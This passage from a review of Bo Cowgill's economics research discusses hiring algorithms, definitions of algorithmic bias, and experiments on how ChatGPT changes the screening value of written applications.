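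Cowgill writes in the introduction that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the paper's theoretical model predicts. But the experiment did not vary how noisy the training data were, so it provides better evidence that the algorithm worked than of why it worked.

The algorithm was also trained to predict who would pass this company's interviews, in which interviewers mostly made up their own questions. If the interviewers were biased, a higher pass rate could partly mean that the algorithm was predicting their preferences. The productivity data partly ease this concern, but they cover only people who had already passed. The experiment covered one job in one place, at an employer that wanted every qualified engineer it could find. Where there are more good applicants than jobs, each extra hire displaces someone else.

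Cowgill originally called the paper "The Labor Market Effects of Hiring through Machine Learning". He still listed it as a working paper on his 2023 CV (Cowgill 2023) but had left it off by May 2026, and no journal appears to have published it. Its results come from a method that counted the words applicants chose themselves for their résumés, and many applicants now use generative AI to help write them.

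### Newer studies

A company that adopts a consistent algorithm loses the accidental exceptions that made learning possible, as Cowgill points out. One remedy is to make exceptions on purpose. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an algorithm that gives applicants credit for uncertainty. If two people have the same predicted chance of being hired, it prefers the one whose prediction is less certain, because the company will learn more from that interview. The researchers compared it with a standard algorithm and with human recruiters, using past applications for jobs in consulting, finance and data science at a Fortune 500 company:

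| | Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms selected far more people whom the company would later hire, but the standard one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. Cowgill, by contrast, had reported that a standard algorithm increased the hiring of racial minorities. His model allows for either result, depending on the historical data an algorithm learns from, so results at one company are a poor guide to results at another.

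Li and colleagues did not run a live trial, so they had to estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done from the results of similar applicants who were. One of their checks relied on the kind of noise Cowgill describes. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others, but the applicants whom strict screeners selected did no better. This suggests that the screeners noticed little that the data left out, which is what Cowgill's model assumes.

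Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied the next stage of selection, the interview, in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised technology jobs in the United States, drew more than 3,000 applicants, and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews. Shortlists based on the AI scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more people from under-represented racial minorities. The AI scores predicted applicants' employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well. Those outcomes are a better test than Cowgill's pass rate because they don't depend on one employer's interviews.

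The recruiters' scores in this study were noisy. They varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer influenced how recruiters judged the later ones. But asking applicants to record their answers on a platform with no interviewer present, as many companies now do, reduced the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points. A live online interview reduced it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded version.

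Companies can also ask a large language model to screen résumés without training it on their own records. In a large randomised experiment by An and colleagues (2025), which VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises, leading models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. By Cowgill's reasoning, this is evidence that the models are biased, but it does not show who would gain or lose if a company adopted one. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the model's choices with those of the recruiters it would replace.

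## Policy arguments on algorithmic bias and experiments on AI users

The résumé experiment compared an algorithm with the recruiters it might replace, and Cowgill wanted regulators to make the same comparison. He and Catherine Tucker of MIT made this case in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* (2019), which surveyed research on the subject and argued that a well-designed algorithm could be "an enormous force for positive social change". They marked the draft as in preparation for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, but no journal version appears to have followed.

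### Regulating outcomes

Cowgill and Tucker think that an algorithm's weights and training data reveal little about its effects, for reasons Cowgill also gave in his résumé paper. They therefore want regulators to set standards for outcomes and leave the engineering to companies. A ban on using gender, for example, is easy to evade because other variables can stand in for it. An advertiser who targets Facebook users interested in the video game *Assassin's Creed* reaches an audience that is over 89 percent male.

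They also discuss the drawbacks of transparency. If companies have to reveal how their algorithms work, rivals can copy them, which weakens the incentive to invent better ones. Disclosure can also weaken security and make it easier for companies to collude. And because an algorithm leaves records that an investigator can search, while a manager may never share the reasons for a decision, a company that fears lawsuits might go back to human judgment even where it is more biased.

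Cowgill and Tucker define bias with a test from the economist Gary Becker. A hiring method is biased if its marginal candidates, the people who were only just hired, are more productive in one group than in another. Suppose a company hires men with an expected output of at least 60 and women with at least 70. It could raise output by replacing a man at 60 with a woman it had rejected at 69, so it is biased against women. Comparing average output might not reveal this bias, since one group may have more strong applicants. American regulators use a cruder measure, the four-fifths rule. If 45 percent of the most successful group passes a job test, at least 36 percent of every other group should pass. A company can satisfy this rule and fail Becker's test, or the reverse.

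Becker's test is easier to apply to algorithms than to people, because an algorithm ranks every applicant and a recruiter usually records only a yes or a no. But somebody has to decide what counts as productivity for the test. Cowgill and Tucker cite a commercial health algorithm that produced racial disparities because its makers had optimised it for the cost of care instead of health. They also acknowledge that the test sets an absolute standard, so an algorithm can fail it and still be less biased than the recruiters.

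Cowgill and Tucker's most optimistic argument is that companies have a financial reason to reduce bias even without fines or bad publicity, because an employer that underrates women, for example, loses good workers. They expect companies to correct bias if vendors and regulators make it cheap to do so.

### Kasy's objection

The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that definitions like Becker's encode the decision-maker's interests. He imagines a company that promotes whoever it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm predicts that Lakisha is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that Jamal is more likely to have elderly relatives to care for, and neither gets a promotion. An economist called to testify finds no bias, because the algorithm is maximising profits as intended.

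In Kasy's model, an employer who wants the highest profit hires an applicant with features *X* whenever

$$m(X) > w,$$

where *m* is the applicant's expected contribution to profits and *w* is the wage. The employer counts as biased only if it could make more money by hiring more of one group and fewer of another. The test therefore catches an employer whose prejudice costs it money and clears one that profits from existing inequality. Kasy would instead ask what a decision does to the welfare of the people it affects, and give more weight to those who are worse off. He would still study bias, as one of the causes of unequal welfare.

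Cowgill and Tucker had conceded much of this five years earlier. They described bias as only one type of unfairness and accepted that accurate demographic profiling could pass Becker's test. They also warned that low expectations can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect little of a group, its members gain less from training, so they train less and confirm the expectation. They suggested accounting for other social goals by adding the value of hiring from an underrepresented group to a worker's productivity and applying the test to the total.

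This answers the charge that Cowgill and Tucker confuse profit with justice, but their argument about incentives is still open to objection. If bias means a departure from maximum profit, removing it raises profit almost by definition. They say that other kinds of fairness are not profitable, so companies have no market incentive to extend them to Lakisha and Jamal. Somebody would have to impose the broader goal on the company, and the essay gives little guidance on how much weight that goal should have.

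### Judges, engineers and managers

Predictions can also change the outcomes they are meant to forecast. Cowgill found an example in Broward County, Florida, where an algorithm called COMPAS estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Judges saw only a low, medium or high risk rating, not the more precise score behind it. Cowgill compared defendants just above and just below the boundaries between ratings, who should have been alike in other ways. Those just above spent an extra one to four weeks in jail before trial, and were then slightly more likely to reoffend within two years. Because the higher rating itself contributed to reoffending, a new algorithm trained on those records would partly reflect the effects of the old one.

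Another possible source of bias is the programmers, who are more often white, male and well paid than Americans in general. When Cowgill and Tucker wrote, there was little evidence on whether these differences affected the algorithms programmers produced. In one study they cite, 29 research teams used the same football data to estimate whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for these players to almost three times the odds, but the researchers reported no systematic differences by the analysts' demographics. Cowgill and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua registered a randomised trial to compare the sources of algorithmic bias, and addressed the question with several co-authors in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020).

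In *The managerial effects of algorithmic fairness activism* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Sandra Matz showed business decision-makers randomly chosen arguments about AI and fairness. Managers who read that algorithmic bias was inescapable became more likely to abandon AI for human review, and expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. They reacted this way even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities and when engineers could feasibly improve it. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice, as Cowgill and Tucker recommend, had the opposite effect.

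The three also tested the common complaint that a "scientific veneer" makes people defer to algorithms. Scientific-sounding language changed managers' choices, but it helped critics of AI as much as its supporters. The results support the essay's concern that criticism of algorithms can push companies back to a worse alternative. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. A manager responsible for a real hiring system might be harder to persuade.

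### Applicants with ChatGPT

Cowgill and Tucker had warned that information that helps predict performance loses its value if people can easily acquire it. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made polished writing easy to produce. A good cover letter had been a costly signal, meaning evidence of ability that is informative because less able people find it harder to produce. Cowgill, Pablo Hernández-Lagos of Yeshiva University and Nataliya Langburd Wright of Columbia studied what happens when AI makes such signals easier to produce.

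AI can make it easier or harder for employers to tell strong applicants from weak ones, depending on the covariance between ability and the gain from AI. The covariance is positive if abler people tend to gain more and negative if they tend to gain less. Suppose that without AI, a strong applicant's letter deserves a score of 8 and a weak applicant's a 5. If AI helps only the weak applicant, the scores might become 8 and 7, and an employer who judges letters with some error will often confuse the two. If AI helps the strong applicant more, the scores might become 11 and 6, and the employer can tell the applicants apart more easily.

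Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, write the quality of a pitch as

$$s = a + e_n + G e_g + \epsilon.$$

Here *a* is effort, *e*ₙ is expertise, *e*ᵍ is the boost from AI and *ε* is noise. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator knows whether AI was available but not how much it helped a particular person. Applicants choose how hard to work by weighing the cost of effort against how much the evaluator will trust the pitch. The evaluator's average squared error is

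$$(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_n^2,$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch, and *σ*ₙ² is the variance of expertise.

The three researchers illustrate this with a variance of 1 for expertise and for noise and 2 for the boost from AI. The average error is 0.50 without AI. It rises to 0.75 with AI if the boost is unrelated to expertise, because differences in how much AI helps people then add noise to the employer's assessment. If the covariance between boost and expertise is 1, the error falls to 0.33. The covariance must exceed about 0.62 for experts' larger gains to reduce the error, so it isn't enough for them to gain slightly more than other people. In theory, AI could also help evaluators by making experts' pitches recognisably worse than everyone else's, but the researchers think this unlikely.

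### The experiment with ChatGPT

The researchers ran the experiment on Prolific in the spring and summer of 2023, with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Half of the study concerned hiring, where the writers had worked in either data science or management consulting. The other half concerned start-ups, with entrepreneurs from either retail or education. Everyone wrote a pitch for their own field and one for the other field, then had the chance to improve both with ChatGPT. Evaluators with hiring or investing experience each read eight randomly assigned pitches, and estimated the chance that each writer had real experience in the field. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, as published in *Management Science*, gives these averages:

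| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the pitch, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Variance of the ratings | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Estimated chance that the writer was an expert | 45% | 45% |
| Squared error of that estimate | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Amount evaluators would pay for a further check | $37.27 | $39.37 |

ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike. Evaluators did not come to think that more of the writers were experts. They said they would pay 6 to 9 percent more for other evidence, such as a background check or market research, though they did not have to spend their own money.

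The main result is that access to ChatGPT lowered screening accuracy by 4 to 9 percent. Columbia Business School announced this as a loss in evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled candidates from less-qualified ones, which makes the result sound firmer than it is. The 4 percent figure is the rise in evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9 percent figure is the rise in squared error on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to small errors. On the ordinary scale, error rose by about 1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

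With ChatGPT, the share of nearly perfect judgments fell from 22 to 19 percent, but the share of the worst mistakes also fell, from 17 to 16 percent. More of the evaluators' judgments therefore had moderate errors.

The evaluators were also poor judges to begin with. The researchers had told them that half the writers were experts, and someone who answered 50 percent every time would have had a squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. Experts wrote only 54 percent of the pitches that evaluators thought at least 80 percent likely to be an expert's, and 44 percent of those they thought at most 20 percent likely. In the model, an evaluator's uncertainty equals the average error, but these evaluators were far too confident, so becoming less certain may have helped them.

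The results differed by country. Among writers from English-speaking countries, Cowgill and colleagues estimated a covariance of −0.034, and errors rose by about 17 percent on the logarithmic scale. Among writers from other countries, such as Poland and Mexico, the covariance was +0.056 and errors fell by a similar amount. Across all writers, the covariance was −0.012, which might be due to chance. The researchers suggest that among people with limited English, those with long experience in a field such as education know enough of its vocabulary to get a good pitch out of ChatGPT, while novices don't.

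This is the best evidence in the study that AI can make screening more accurate, but it only partly fits the model. Under the model, a positive covariance should make pitches more varied, but the estimates imply that they became more alike in these countries too. ChatGPT should also have improved pitches more in these countries than in the others, but it improved them less. The change in evaluators' uncertainty did not clearly differ between the two groups of countries.

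Another weakness of the design is that the ChatGPT version was always a second draft. Some of the improvement might have come from revising, and no group revised its pitches without ChatGPT for comparison. According to the published paper, evaluators learned which writers had used ChatGPT, but Cowgill has said in an interview that they learned only who had access to it. Most employers don't know for certain whether a writer used ChatGPT or had access to it.

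### Objections from two economists

Cowgill gave that interview to Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who host the podcast *Justified Posteriors*. He presented the study as a proof of concept and the covariance as something researchers could measure elsewhere. He thought the covariance was often negative because strong candidates already score near the maximum on many tests. A harder task, such as an open-ended data analysis, would let them show what they can do with AI.

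Fradkin doubted that the study included any real experts in data science, since they would not take part for $12 an hour. Cowgill replied that the theory only needs some people to know more than others. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it does not show that the effect would be the same size in hiring at a real company, and Fradkin said he would not take the numbers literally. Fradkin also thought no sensible investor would decide whether to back a start-up on a written pitch alone, while Cowgill pointed out that most founders are turned down based on what they write, before they get a meeting.

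Benzell asked whether a model is informative if it allows AI to either help or harm screening. He also observed that if the effect depends so much on the setting, one experiment can reveal little about others. Cowgill agreed that his results did not show what would happen everywhere.

Fradkin's most substantial objection was that cover letters mainly show effort or interest in the job, not skill. Data from real applications are relevant to this claim.

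### Real job applications

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications submitted between January 2021 and July 2024 for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. In April 2023, the website introduced its own AI tool for writing applications. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely a large sample of the applications matched the job description. They did not count text as tailored if the worker had copied it almost word for word from another application.

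Before ChatGPT, an increase of one standard deviation in an application's tailoring score improved a worker's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. The scores did reflect effort, as Fradkin supposed, since the same worker scored higher after spending more time on an application. But effort also predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully, so employers were right to care about it.

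By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase in the score was worth only about $15. Among applications written with the website's AI tool, higher scores were associated with less time spent on the application, and scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. Much else in the market was changing over the same period, so these changes can't isolate the effect of AI as an experiment could. However, the employers studied were choosing whom to pay, unlike Cowgill's evaluators.

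Cowgill told Benzell and Fradkin that the Freelancer.com evidence seemed to fit a negative covariance. But the standard deviation of the scores there rose from 3.0 to 4.6, whereas the pitches in his experiment became more alike. In his model, pitches can become both more varied and less informative if the boost from AI has little to do with ability. That may be what happened on Freelancer.com, where some applicants used AI and others didn't.

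Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then simulated it without workers' ability to signal through their applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tended to charge more, so they were hired less often when employers had little besides price to judge by. Wages fell by 5 percent, which roughly offset employers' losses from weaker hires. The simulation assumes that applications carry no information, so its figures are not estimates of how much hiring had changed by 2024.

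Cowgill and his co-authors note that AI companies can influence the covariance through the tools they choose to build. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models such a company and shows that it can profit from building a better tool for weak applicants, because strong applicants then buy more AI help to stay ahead. Employers may still learn exactly who is able, but applicants can end up spending more to prove their ability than they did before AI.
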